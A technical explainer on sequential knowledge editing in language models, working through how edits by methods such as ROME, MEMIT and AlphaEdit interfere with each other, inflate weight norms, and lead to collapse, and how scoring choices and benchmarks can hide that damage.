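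The difference v − Wκ is the residual, the gap between what the matrix should return and what it returns now. If there is no gap, the weights don't change. The term (C⁻¹κ)ᵀ sets the direction of the change, and the division scales it so that the edited matrix returns exactly v for κ. Of the many changes that would achieve this, ROME's formula gives the one that disturbs the outputs for the Wikipedia keys least, measured by total squared error.

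### What a second edit does to the first

Let κ₁ be the key for the Space Needle and κ₂ the key for Gazi University. After the first edit, the matrix W₁ returns v₁ for κ₁, so the model answers "Paris". The second edit adds its own update to W₁. Multiplying the resulting matrix, W₂, by κ₁ gives the new output for the Space Needle:

W₂κ₁ = v₁ + (v₂ − W₁κ₂) · (κ₂ᵀC⁻¹κ₁) / (κ₂ᵀC⁻¹κ₂)

The fraction is a single number that measures how much the two keys overlap, so the output for the Space Needle shifts by the second edit's residual times this overlap. An isolated test never includes this shift. It is zero only if the second residual is zero or if κ₂ᵀC⁻¹κ₁ = 0, meaning the keys are orthogonal (at right angles) as measured by C⁻¹.

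The effect is easy to check by hand with a matrix of only two weights, which maps a key of two numbers to one number. Let C be the identity matrix, so that it drops out of the formula, and let W₀ = (0, 0). The first edit has key κ₁ = (1, 0) and target 1, and the second has key κ₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and target −1.

The first edit has a residual of 1 and changes W to (1, 0). This matrix returns 0.6 for κ₂, so the second edit's residual is −1 − 0.6 = −1.6. Its update is −1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.96, −1.28), and W becomes (0.04, −1.28). The second answer is now exact, but the first has fallen from 1 to 0.04.

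| Procedure | W | Output for κ₁ (target 1) | Output for κ₂ (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edit alone | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second edit alone | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | −1 |
| First, then second | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 |
| Second, then first | (1, −0.8) | 1 | −0.04 |
| Both solved together | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |

Each of the two edits scores perfectly on its own, and when one follows the other, the second scores perfectly in either order. A researcher who scored each edit immediately after applying it would record two successes and not notice that the second edit had damaged the first.

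The two requests don't conflict. The first target requires the first weight to be 1, and the second then requires 0.6 + 0.8w = −1, so the second weight, w, is −2. The sequence misses this solution because the second update doesn't take κ₁ into account. ROME's C protects keys common in Wikipedia but contains no record of earlier edits. Repeating the two edits in order would bring the first answer back up to about 0.65, and further rounds would bring it closer to 1.

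The second edit's update is also larger when it follows the first edit than it would be alone. Its length is 1.6 instead of 1 because the first edit pushed the output for κ₂ in the wrong direction.

In a real model the output is a vector of thousands of numbers, and a small shift often leaves the answer unchanged. Liu, Si and colleagues (*Beyond the Covariance Trap*, 2026) measured how much random noise they could add to a new value before the model began to lose the edited answer. For isolated edits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the noise vector could reach an average length of 92.9 before this happened. A margin like this could let an edit survive many small disturbances and then fail fairly suddenly.

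In methods that edit several layers, such as MEMIT, a later edit to a lower layer can also interfere by changing κ₁ itself, because the key at a higher layer depends on the output of the layers below. The formula above holds κ₁ fixed, which is right for ROME because ROME edits only one layer.

### How much real keys overlap

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended the calculation to a sequence of any length. After n edits, the output for the j-th edited fact has shifted by

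Σ p(κᵢ, κⱼ) · (vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁κᵢ), summed over i = j + 1, …, n

where p(κᵢ, κⱼ) = κᵢᵀC⁻¹κⱼ / κᵢᵀC⁻¹κᵢ is the overlap from the two-edit case. The first edit collects a shift from every later one, and the last edit collects none. A fact that nobody edited collects a shift from all n edits. An isolated locality test measures the effect of just one of these terms.

Hu and colleagues then computed the overlaps in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Most overlaps were very close to zero, but a minority of pairs overlapped much more, and this pattern appeared in every layer of every model they examined. Larger models had smaller overlaps. Their favored explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so has to use directions that are only nearly orthogonal.

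Small overlaps between keys can add up over many edits. Liu, Si and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.04 between the keys of different subjects, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means the same direction. If 1,000 later edits each overlap with the first by 0.04 and all have residuals of the same length, the total shift depends on the directions of the residuals. Random directions partly cancel, giving a shift of about 0.04 × √1,000, or 1.3 times the length of one residual. If the residuals all point the same way, the shift is 40 times that length. Hu and colleagues describe interference as growing linearly, as it would if the residuals all pointed the same way. But they also found that overlaps average about zero, which suggests a good deal of cancellation, so the shift is probably closer to the random case, at least early in a sequence. This estimate is rough because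 the 0.04 figure leaves out C⁻¹.

Hu and colleagues seem to overstate the role of superposition when they call it the fundamental reason that sequential editing fails. In the two-weight example, the keys overlap heavily, yet a joint solution still satisfies both targets. The same holds in larger matrices for any set of keys in which none is a combination of the others. Each key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 numbers, so such a set can contain thousands of keys. MEMIT's results fit this, since it retains far more facts when it inserts them in one batch than one by one. Overlap makes interference possible, but the amount also depends on whether each update takes the earlier edits into account.

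Hu and colleagues' argument is stronger when applied to the model's original knowledge. A model may store far more facts than a key has dimensions, in which case no update can leave all of them exactly as they were.

### Two edits to the same subject

Overlap is greatest when two edits share a subject. ROME's key comes from the last token of the subject's name, which in a model that reads from left to right can't contain information about the words that follow. "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and "The Space Needle opened in the year" therefore give almost the same key. If κ₁ = κ₂, the overlap is 1 and the formula becomes

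W₂κ₁ = v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) = v₂

The second value completely replaces the first. Some of the first fact may still survive, because the search for v₂ starts from the layer's current output, v₁, and adds a correction to it, but nothing in the search requires it to preserve "Paris".

This would explain why, in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, the first edit of a sequence scored much lower when the last edit had the same subject. The tests covered ROME, MEMIT and PMET on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, with facts from S²RKE, a benchmark that averages 4.9 facts per subject. CounterFact averages 1.1, so an ordinary CounterFact sequence rarely contains two edits with the same subject.

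A second experiment tested whether the keys cause this disturbance. It used MEMIT to insert pairs of facts into GPT-J and compared the cosine similarity of their keys with the efficacy of the first edit. When both facts had the same subject, the similarity was close to 1 and efficacy was well below that for pairs with different subjects. This fits the formula, but two facts about one subject are also related in meaning, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of related meaning from that of similar keys.

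Shared subjects barely affected fine-tuning, MEND and KN (a method that edits individual neurons). These methods don't compute a key from the subject's name the way ROME does, which supports the explanation. They also edited less successfully overall, so their success rates had less room to fall.

Inserting both facts in one batch doesn't solve the problem, and S²RKE scores fell in batch editing too. One matrix can't return two different values for the same key, so a least-squares solution returns something between them. Liu, Si and colleagues found that a single shared value can instead make the model give both answers, but that such values are fragile. They tolerated noise averaging 23.3, compared with 92.9 for a value that encoded only one fact. The usual wording still produced the edited answers, but questions and instructions about the same facts often didn't.

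They blame part of this fragility on C. The keys for different wordings of a fact had similarities of 0.88 to 0.92, but multiplying by C⁻¹ magnifies differences in directions that are rare in ordinary text. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the average shift in the layer's output between wordings from 26.1 to 17.4. They argue that the replacement is safe because the keys of different subjects are already nearly orthogonal. It may be safe for a few edits, but the sum over 1,000 edits shows why the small remaining overlaps between keys could matter in a long sequence.

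Masked diffusion language models offer a way to test the explanation. They fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, so a subject's token can draw on the words after it. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced how one such model, LLaDA-8B, recalls facts. Its first attention layer copies the wording of the relation into the subject's position, and the connections that do this account for 84% of the layer's effect on recall. The key for the Space Needle's city should therefore differ from the key for its opening year. If shared keys cause the interference, edits to the same subject should disturb each other less in such a model. Guo and colleagues used their finding for another purpose, to make edits hold up when a question is reworded or reversed.

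### How fast the weights can grow

The overlap formula describes damage to particular facts, but over a long sequence of edits, the whole matrix can also drift far from its original state. Researchers often track this drift with the Frobenius norm, ‖W‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, proved upper bounds on this norm after t edits. The bounds depend on how much each update takes earlier edits into account:

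| What the update takes into account | Example | Most that t edits can add to ‖W₀‖ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text and the new edit | MEMIT | t · r / (2√λ) |
| The keys of earlier edits as well | AlphaEdit | (r · b / α) · (1 + log t) |
| All edits, so that each step matches the batch solution | Batch-equivalent editing | r · b / α |

Here r is the largest residual in the sequence and b is the longest key. λ measures how well the keys from ordinary text cover the direction they cover least, and α measures the same for keys in general.

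The growth rates come from the largest change that each edit can make. If the update ignores history, this limit is the same for every edit, so t edits can add up to t times that limit. If the update protects earlier keys, the limit for the s-th edit shrinks in proportion to 1/s, because the number of keys to protect grows. The limit on the total change is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which grows about as fast as log t. A batch-equivalent method computes one joint solution for all the edits so far, and the size of that solution has a fixed limit.

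Liu, Liu and colleagues show that these rates can occur, using an example with a single weight, which here starts at zero. Every key and every residual is 1. After 1,000 edits, the weight is 500 with no history, about 6.5 with protected keys and just under 1 with the batch solution. The example is deliberately harsh because it keeps the residual at 1 however far the weight has moved, whereas repeated requests for a fixed target would need less change each time.

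The proofs assume that the residuals and keys never exceed r and b, and that the keys cover every direction to at least a minimum degree. For the logarithmic and constant bounds, the edited keys alone have to meet this second condition. Liu, Liu and colleagues state it for sequences that grow without limit. In Llama-3-8B, a key has 14,336 numbers, so fewer than 14,336 edited keys can't cover every direction, and the 10,000-edit runs on that model are too short for those two proofs to apply. The measured norms for the three kinds of method still fell in the order that the theory suggests.

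The bounds limit the worst case but don't predict the actual norm, because real edits can partly cancel. The norm can still change under a constant bound. Between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT raised the norm of one edited layer from 170 to 212 and that of the next layer from 177 to 189.

Weights can grow faster than predicted if the residuals get longer. Liu, Liu and colleagues saw this in a version of MEMIT that protects earlier keys. The norm of its weights shot up at around 6,000 edits, as its scores fell sharply. They point out that this doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds only for constant r, because r changes when residuals grow with the weights. But the theorem is therefore little help in understanding the moment of collapse.

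The norm is also an imperfect measure of damage. In the two-weight example, the joint solution (1, −2) has a norm of 2.24 and gets both answers right. After the sequential edits, the norm is only 1.28, but one of the answers is no longer right.

### A feedback loop between weights and values

Liu, Zhu and colleagues give a reason for the residuals to grow. They start from an exact formula for how one edit changes the norm, with C set to the identity:

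‖W_new‖² = ‖W_old‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖κ‖²

Here v_old is what the matrix returned for the key before the edit, and v_new is the value that replaces it. In the two-weight example, the second edit replaces an output of 0.6 with −1, so the squared norm rises from 1 to 1 + (1 − 0.36) = 1.64. The norm grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one.

In their measurements, both lengths increased as the weights grew, but the length of the new values increased faster. A larger matrix leads to longer new values, and writing those values enlarges the matrix further. The squared norm then grows by a roughly constant percentage per edit. At 1% per edit, 500 edits would multiply it by about 145.

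In MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B and GPT-J, the logarithm of the norm rose in nearly a straight line, which is evidence of exponential growth. The layer's outputs on 1,000 unrelated factual prompts also drifted away from their original range, much further after 500 edits than after 100. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training, which could explain why damage spreads to abilities unrelated to the edited facts.

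Norm-Anchor Scaling breaks the loop by scaling every new value to a typical length, which it measures with trial edits to the unedited model. As the matrix's norm grows, the old outputs get longer but the new values don't, so the formula starts to reduce the norm.

On CounterFact with Llama-3-8B, the scaling delayed MEMIT's collapse from about 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit had collapsed at about 4,000 edits without the scaling, but with it AlphaEdit lasted through all 21,000 edits in the test. Together with the nearly unchanged isolated scores, this is good evidence that long values contribute to collapse. But MEMIT still collapsed at 1,500 edits even though every new value had a normal length, so the loop can't be the only cause. The scaling doesn't remove the overlap between keys or make MEMIT account for earlier edits.

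### Damage to the dominant directions

Two changes with the same norm can do very different amounts of harm, depending on which part of the matrix they affect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, studied this with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part maps one input direction to one output direction, with a strength given by a number called its singular value. The strongest parts are called dominant.

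Rebuilding the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3-8B from only their strongest parts, which made up 5% of the total strength, was enough to recover about 62.6% of the model's performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. In a second test, random changes of equal norm sharply reduced performance when added to the strongest groups of parts but had little effect when added to the weakest. This is the clearest evidence that the norm alone doesn't determine the damage.

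To see what editing does to these parts, they used MEMIT to apply 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in 20 rounds of 100. By the last round, individual dominant directions were nearly orthogonal to the original ones, and the model had almost completely collapsed. The timing does not fully fit a simple account in which the rotation caused the collapse. Performance began to fall quickly after round 10, but the overall similarity of the dominant part dropped sharply only after about round 15. Individual directions had been rotating gradually before then, which may have caused the early damage. Some of the rotation may also be a symptom of edits having already overwhelmed the matrix.

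Their remedy, REVIVE, changes the update instead of the value. It expresses each update in terms of the original matrix's directions, deletes every component that reads from or writes to a dominant direction, and applies the rest. The filtered update may no longer return exactly v for the edited key. Even so, after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, MEMIT's efficacy was 95.6% with REVIVE and 62.3% without it.

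REVIVE was less successful at protecting neighboring facts. Locality was 62.2% after those edits, compared with 48.1% for plain MEMIT and 89.7% before any editing. Keeping the dominant directions intact seems to preserve general ability much better than it preserves individual facts. The overlap formula would lead us to expect this, because an update that avoids the dominant directions can still overlap with the key of a similar organization in Ankara.

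REVIVE also limited the growth of the norm, so it is hard to say which account its success supports. In one layer of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm from 106 to 20,947 without REVIVE, but only to 163 with it. The same measurements suggest a limit to the exponential account. Without REVIVE, the norm reached 5,590 after 2,000 edits and 8,650 after 4,000, whereas continued exponential growth would have taken it to roughly 300,000. These edits were applied in batches of 100, while Liu, Zhu and colleagues applied one at a time, but exponential growth probably describes the approach to collapse better than what follows it.

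## What happens to a model as edits accumulate

Interference between edits eventually shows in a model's answers, in four ways:

| Symptom | Example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| New edits stop taking | The Gazi University edit doesn't produce "Glasgow" | Efficacy of each edit, scored right after it |
| Earlier edits are lost | The model no longer places the Space Needle in Paris | Retention, by repeating the prompts of earlier edits |
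| Neighboring facts change | The model moves Pike Place Market to Paris | Locality prompts, compared with the base model's answers |
| General abilities decline | The model fails at arithmetic or repeats one word | Benchmarks on unrelated tasks, and samples of the model's text |

Retention can be measured as a share of the edits that worked at first or as a share of all edits attempted. If 80 of 100 edits worked at first and 60 of those still hold, retention is 75% by the first measure and 60% by the second. The second measure doesn't distinguish edits that were lost from edits that never worked.

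A model can show one symptom without the others. In *SAKE*, Yang and colleagues scored edits to audio-language models immediately and again after five more edits. They also counted how many answers to general-knowledge text questions still matched the base model's. On one model, Audio Flamingo 3, WISE and UnKE, a method that retrains a whole layer, failed in opposite ways.

| Method | Edits that work at once | Edits that hold five edits later | Text answers unchanged at once | Text answers unchanged five edits later |
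|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 100% | 26% | 90% | 90% |
| UnKE | 98% | 72% | 44% | 8% |

WISE lost most of its edits without further harm to the text answers, while UnKE kept most of its edits but nearly every text answer changed. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether a study reports lost edits or changed text answers.

### The moment of scoring

Let a(i, t) be 1 if the model passes the test for edit i after t edits in total, and 0 if it fails. For a sequence of n edits, a paper may report any of three averages over i:

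- right after each edit: the average of a(i, i)
- after a gap of g later edits: the average of a(i, i + g)
- once at the end: the average of a(i, n)

Suppose a method's edits all work at first, but each one disappears when the 100th later edit arrives. Testing each edit immediately gives a score of 100%, as does testing it 50 edits later, but testing it 100 edits later gives 0%. If all the edits are tested at the end of the run, the same behavior gives a score of 100% after 100 edits, 50% after 200 and 10% after 1,000, because only the last 100 edits still hold.

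Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024) reported both immediate and cumulative scores in *Navigating the Dual Facets*. They made 100 sequential zsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B and also ran eight benchmarks of general ability, on which the unedited model averaged 32.7.

| Method | Efficacy of the latest edit | Efficacy over all 100 edits | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 93.3 | 52.3 | 18.3 |
| MEMIT | 87.7 | 0.07 | 3.1 |
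| MEND | 13.6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 99.8 | 32.7 |

MEMIT scores nearly as well as ROME in the first column but retains almost nothing in the second. The 0.07 there may be a mistake for 7%, since the other entries are percentages, but 7% would still be very low. MEMIT could still make the model give a new answer, but the model was no longer useful for anything else.

GRACE looks perfect here, but it scored only 30.2% on reworded questions. A model that has learned the answer to "Who is the CEO of Apple?" may fail to answer "Who leads Apple as CEO?" Lin and colleagues set a small radius for each codebook entry, which protected the model's other abilities, but most rewordings fell outside it.

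A score taken only at the end, as in EasyEdit's sequential setting, doesn't separate edits that failed at first from edits that worked but were later lost. The same limit applies to Tang and colleagues' results on CRAFT, a dataset of recent Chinese statistics and company accounts. They score only the final model and report that ROME and WISE hardly ever edit successfully.

### Retention by gap in *SAKE*

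Scoring at fixed gaps shows how quickly edits disappear. Yang and colleagues did this for eight methods on three audio-language models. WISE made every edit successfully on all three, but how long the edits lasted varied greatly:

| Model | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 | Gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 100% | 78% | 74% | 62% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 100% | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 100% | 84% | 42% | 26% |

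Each figure comes from 50 trials, so a single trial shifts it by two points, and the small rises on Qwen2-Audio are probably noise. The differences between models are far too large to be noise. On DeSTA2.5-Audio, more than half of the total loss came with the next edit.

Edits made by fine-tuning the connector, which passes sound information to the language model, lasted well on two of the models. After five more edits, 98% still held on Qwen2-Audio and 94% on Audio Flamingo 3, but only 46% on DeSTA2.5-Audio.

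New edits can start to fail soon after the first one. On DeSTA2.5-Audio, MEND succeeded on 95% of isolated edits, but in sequences only nine of 50 edits (18%) succeeded when tested immediately after they were made. Ten of those 50 were the first in their sequence, so they started from the base model. At MEND's isolated success rate, nine or ten of them would succeed, so MEND probably failed on almost every later edit. About 44% of the outputs in these runs were degenerate, repeating the same characters or words. On Audio Flamingo 3, MEND produced no degenerate outputs and kept 94% of its edits at a gap of five.

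These ten-edit sequences are long enough to expose fast forgetting, but a method that passes could still fail after 50 or 500 edits.

### Slow forgetting, then sudden failure

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* was an early detailed study of much longer sequences. The researchers drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts and never edited the same subject twice within a sample. They applied each sample, one fact at a time, to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using ROME, MEND and constrained fine-tuning. They ran MEMIT for longer, making 2,000 edits to GPT-J in the main experiment.

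The researchers scored each new edit immediately. About every ten edits, they counted how many earlier successful edits the model had lost and tested it on four language tasks from GLUE, with 200 examples each.

| Method | New edits | Earlier edits | GLUE tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | Nearly all work | Lost quickly, with only a handful left at any time | Gradual decline |
| MEND | Often fail before 100 edits | All lost before 100 edits | Zero before 100 edits |
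| ROME | Nearly all work until a turning point | Slow loss, then sudden loss | Gradual decline, then zero |
| MEMIT | Most work until a turning point | Slower loss than with ROME, then sudden loss | Steady on GPT-J for most of the run, gradual decline on GPT-2 XL |

Constrained fine-tuning shows most clearly why scoring only the newest edit is not enough. Its immediate efficacy stayed close to perfect throughout, but at any point the model retained only a few of its edits.

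With ROME, efficacy also stayed near 100% for a long time and gave almost no sign that the model was getting worse. Meanwhile, locality fell steadily, GLUE scores drifted down and the model gradually lost earlier edits. Then it lost a huge number of earlier edits at once, its GLUE scores dropped to zero and new edits began to fail. After the collapse, GPT-J continued a sentence about *The Tonight Show* by writing "CBS" over and over.

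This turning point came after about 100 edits in one sample and about 1,000 in another from the same dataset. The edited layer's weights also moved away from their original values, slowly at first and then in jumps that coincided with the sudden losses.

With MEMIT, the sudden phase began after about 1,400 edits to GPT-J in the main sample. It began at a similar point in the other samples, below 1,500 edits, so MEMIT was more predictable than ROME. Before the collapse, the model also lost about a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME. GPT-2 XL lasted until around 4,000 MEMIT edits, but it lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before that.

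These results seem to contradict Meng and colleagues, who found that ROME degraded in GPT-J after only 32 CounterFact edits. Much of the difference probably comes from when the edits were scored. Meng and colleagues tested all the facts they had inserted, while the near-perfect efficacy here was measured on the newest edits.

### General abilities on Llama-2-7B

The GLUE tasks are narrow yes-or-no classifications. Lin and colleagues used benchmarks that cover exam knowledge, common sense, logic, reading, languages other than English, and code. The unedited model's average score was 32.7. After ten edits with either ROME or MEMIT, the average was 32.6. After 20 edits, it was 26.8 with ROME and 20.3 with MEMIT. With MEND, it had already fallen to 23.8 after ten edits.

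Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested the same model with up to 1,000 CounterFact edits. Both studies used MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, so their results after 100 edits can be compared:

| Method | Lin and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 46.8% | 45.9% |
| ROME | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 22.9% | 44.3% |
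| MEND | 25.4% | 45.8% |
| GRACE | 46.8% | 0% |

A ruined model scores about 25% in one column and 0% in the other because the two studies obtained its answers differently. Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the four options, so even a broken model always picked one and was right about a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues had the model write its answer, so a model that wrote nonsense got no questions right.

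After accounting for that, the studies agree about ROME but disagree about the other three methods. For MEMIT, they differ partly on timing, since the model's performance in the second study also fell to zero by 500 edits. The different datasets and settings may explain the delay.

The radius of GRACE's codebook entries likely explains the collapse that Li and colleagues saw, since Lin and colleagues report that a larger radius damages general abilities.

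The MEND result is harder to believe. After 1,000 edits, the model scored 45.7% on MMLU, almost the same as before editing, and GPT-2 XL was equally unaffected. The paper's text lists MEND among the methods that degrade, but its tables show no decline. The tables report only general abilities, not whether the edits worked, so a model whose edits had no effect, or one that the code had reset, would get the same scores. Two other studies found that MEND failed within 100 edits, so this result is weak evidence that MEND is safe.

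The same editing method can damage one model far more than another. PMET left Llama-2-7B at 45.7% on MMLU after 1,000 edits, but Mistral-7B fell from 62.3% to zero within 20 edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models returned empty strings or random characters.

### How benchmarks can mislead

In Li and colleagues' results, arithmetic often seems to decline first, although they conclude that editing harms different abilities about equally. After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had fallen by nearly a third, from 14.4% to 9.9%. Its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU had fallen by less than a twentieth. Arithmetic may give earlier warning of damage than a multiple-choice exam because a worked solution has several steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the answer.

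Multiple-choice scores can stay high even when the model can no longer write coherent text. Lin and colleagues used ROME to edit the 25th layer of LLaMA-2-7B and then tested it on CommonsenseQA, taking the first token of each reply as the answer. After 100 edits, the score remained high because the model still picked the right letter, but the text that followed was nonsense. The perplexity of the replies, which is higher when the text is less predictable to a separate language model, had risen from 7.6 after one edit to 9,830.

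Some scores rise as edits break a model. After 100 ROME edits, Mistral-7B scored zero on MMLU and arithmetic, but its score on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can tell hateful statements from harmless ones, had risen from 42.5% to 56.7%. The ToxiGen scores 56.7% and 43.3% recur throughout the results for broken models. They add up to 100%, as they would if some broken models labelled every statement hateful and others labelled every statement harmless.

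Both studies also conclude that larger models withstand editing better, but the evidence is thin. Lin and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model held up better than the 7-billion-parameter one on code and other languages, but not on exam knowledge or common sense. Li and colleagues made ten ROME edits to Pythia models of several sizes. The 1B and 2.8B models kept MMLU scores of 25.5% and 22.7%, while the 6.9B and 12B models fell below 3%. MEMIT also lasted through more edits on GPT-2 XL than on GPT-J, which has four times as many parameters.

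The evidence is also mixed on whether instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, helps models withstand edits. After 100 MEMIT edits, the chat version of Llama-2-7B had kept more of its arithmetic ability than the base version. But the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B scored zero on every test, while the base version still scored 24.6% on MMLU.

### Newer models and the five-edit test

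Newer models still deteriorate, and Llama-3-8B collapsed under both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Anand's results on retrieved documents suggest a kind of harm that ordinary benchmarks would miss.

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of models, with 13 that ranged from 1 billion to 123 billion parameters and included Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The researchers used AlphaEdit to edit facts in biology, economics, history and physics, with between 1 and 10,000 training samples, and tested the models with four-option questions. Editing raised accuracy within the edited subject, to 50–60% in economics, but made answers in unrelated subjects less stable. This trade-off was smaller in larger models but still present. The experiments vary the amount of editing data, so they don't show how well one edit holds up as later edits are made.

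Luo and colleagues made five edits in sequence, and accuracy on the first edited fact fell only from 55.0% to 53.5%. This is mildly encouraging, but five edits are very little evidence of what happens over a long sequence.

Only four edits followed the first one. If accuracy kept falling at the same rate, about 0.4 points per edit, it would reach the guessing level of 25% after about 80 later edits. It might also stay almost flat for hundreds of edits and then collapse, as ROME's scores did on GPT-J, or level off and never collapse. The five-edit result is consistent with all three patterns. It is also consistent with no change in accuracy, because even with 1,000 test questions, the standard error of a score near 55% would be about 1.6 points.

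Earlier results show that such a short run can be misleading. After five ROME edits, Llama-2-7B scored 45.9% on MMLU, the same as before editing. After 50 edits it scored 27.0%, and after 100 it could barely answer a question.

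## Telling one harmful edit from accumulated damage

When a model collapses at edit 700, that edit may be harmful in itself, or the previous 699 may have damaged the model so much that almost any further edit would have made it collapse. To help tell these apart, the researcher resets the model to its unedited state, applies edit 700 alone and tests the result. If the model collapses again, the edit is harmful in itself. If it doesn't, the collapse also depended on the earlier edits.

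Repeating the sequence without edit 700 makes the diagnosis more precise:

| Edit 700 alone | Sequence without edit 700 | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | No collapse | Edit 700 |
| No collapse | Collapse at about the same point | Accumulated damage |
| Collapse | Collapse at about the same point | Both, so removing edit 700 gains little |
| No collapse | No collapse | Edit 700 harms only a model that earlier edits have changed |

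### Disabling edits in ROME and MEMIT

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* applied the fresh-model check to the sudden collapses in its long ROME runs. The researchers made each edit that had triggered a collapse again, this time as the first edit to an unedited model. The model still broke, so they called these "disabling edits". On average, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ from their original values, about 400 times as far as a normal edit (8.2 × 10⁻⁷). ROME inserted the new fact each time, so measuring efficacy did not reveal the damage.

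MEMIT gave the opposite result. The fact that broke the model late in a sequence did no such harm when the researchers inserted it first. They suggest that MEMIT is safer because it spreads each change over several layers. Its formula offers another possible reason. For a single edit, the change to one layer works out as

r(C⁻¹κ)ᵀ / (1 + κᵀC⁻¹κ)

where r is that layer's share of the residual. The denominator can never fall below 1, so division can't inflate the update. ROME's formula has no such floor, and this turned out to matter.

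### Testing every CounterFact edit on a fresh model

A long run can reveal only the disabling edits that happen to be in it. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, instead used ROME to apply each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of GPT-J. Running full benchmarks on every edited model would have taken too long, so they first measured perplexity on 50 ordinary English sentences:

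perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the edited model gives to the i-th token of the text, and N is the number of tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50, about the same as GPT-J's before editing. The edited model itself does the scoring, unlike in Lin and colleagues' test.

Some edits raised the perplexity enormously. Yang and colleagues tested the 30 models with the highest perplexity on physical common sense (PIQA), choosing the end of a passage (HellaSwag) and predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA). Performance fell to near the level of guessing. The worst model's LAMBADA accuracy dropped from 61.4% to zero.

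They then extended the search to four editing methods, three models and two datasets, which took about 43 days on one A100 GPU. They counted any perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse and report single-edit collapses only for ROME on CounterFact, with 77 on GPT-2 XL, 85 on GPT-J and 21 on Llama-2-7B.

About one edit in 258 disables GPT-J. At this rate, roughly a third of random sequences would include a disabling edit in their first 100 edits, and only about 2% would have none in 1,000 edits. This could explain why ROME's turning point varied so widely between samples. MEMIT's varied less, as expected if the damage builds up over many edits.

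### Why the usual scores missed the collapses

Two of the edits to GPT-2 XL show how badly locality can misjudge the state of a model:

| Edit | Locality | Perplexity | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.39 | 70.8% |
| Maker of Motion, from Apple to Microsoft | 1 | 6,274.74 | 54.6% |
| Headquarters of Vanderbilt University, from Nashville to Toronto | 0 | 68.38 | 70.8% |

The Motion edit got a perfect locality score although it left the model barely better than chance on PIQA, which has two options per question. The Vanderbilt edit failed on locality but did no measurable harm to general ability. Yang and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the small number of locality questions and the simplicity of the task, which asks the model only to complete a few tokens. Locality doesn't test whether the model works, but it is still useful, since a user would want to know that the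 Vanderbilt edit had changed an unrelated answer.

They also suspect that earlier studies missed the collapses by testing samples or reporting averages. The numbers support this. Even if all 77 disabling edits had reduced GPT-2 XL's locality to zero, the average over CounterFact's 21,919 records would have fallen by less than 0.3 points. Those edits can explain only about a tenth of ROME's 2.7-point fall, so most of it must have come from ordinary edits that each did a little harm.

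### Hard and ordinary edits in sequence

The collapses on the three models involved 107 different CounterFact records. Yang and colleagues applied these "hard" edits in sequence, and compared the result with a sequence of 107 edits drawn at random from the remaining records. On Llama-2-7B, the two sequences ended as follows:

| Method | Perplexity, ordinary edits | LAMBADA, ordinary edits | Perplexity, hard edits | LAMBADA, hard edits |
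|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 37.25 | 68.1% | 37.25 | 68.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 2,170 | 0.02% | 2,120 | 0.02% |
| MEND | 44,600 | 0% | 40,700 | 0% |
| ROME | 37.5 | 67.3% | 119 billion | 0% |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 49.2% | 68,500 | 0% |

Fine-tuning and MEND ruined the model with either set of facts, but whether ROME did so depended on which set was used.

No single hard edit had broken a fresh model under MEMIT, but a sequence of them did. The same number of ordinary edits left the model damaged but working. Damage therefore accumulated much faster for some facts than for others. A fresh-model test that records only whether the model collapsed would miss this difference, so it should also record how much each edit changed the model.

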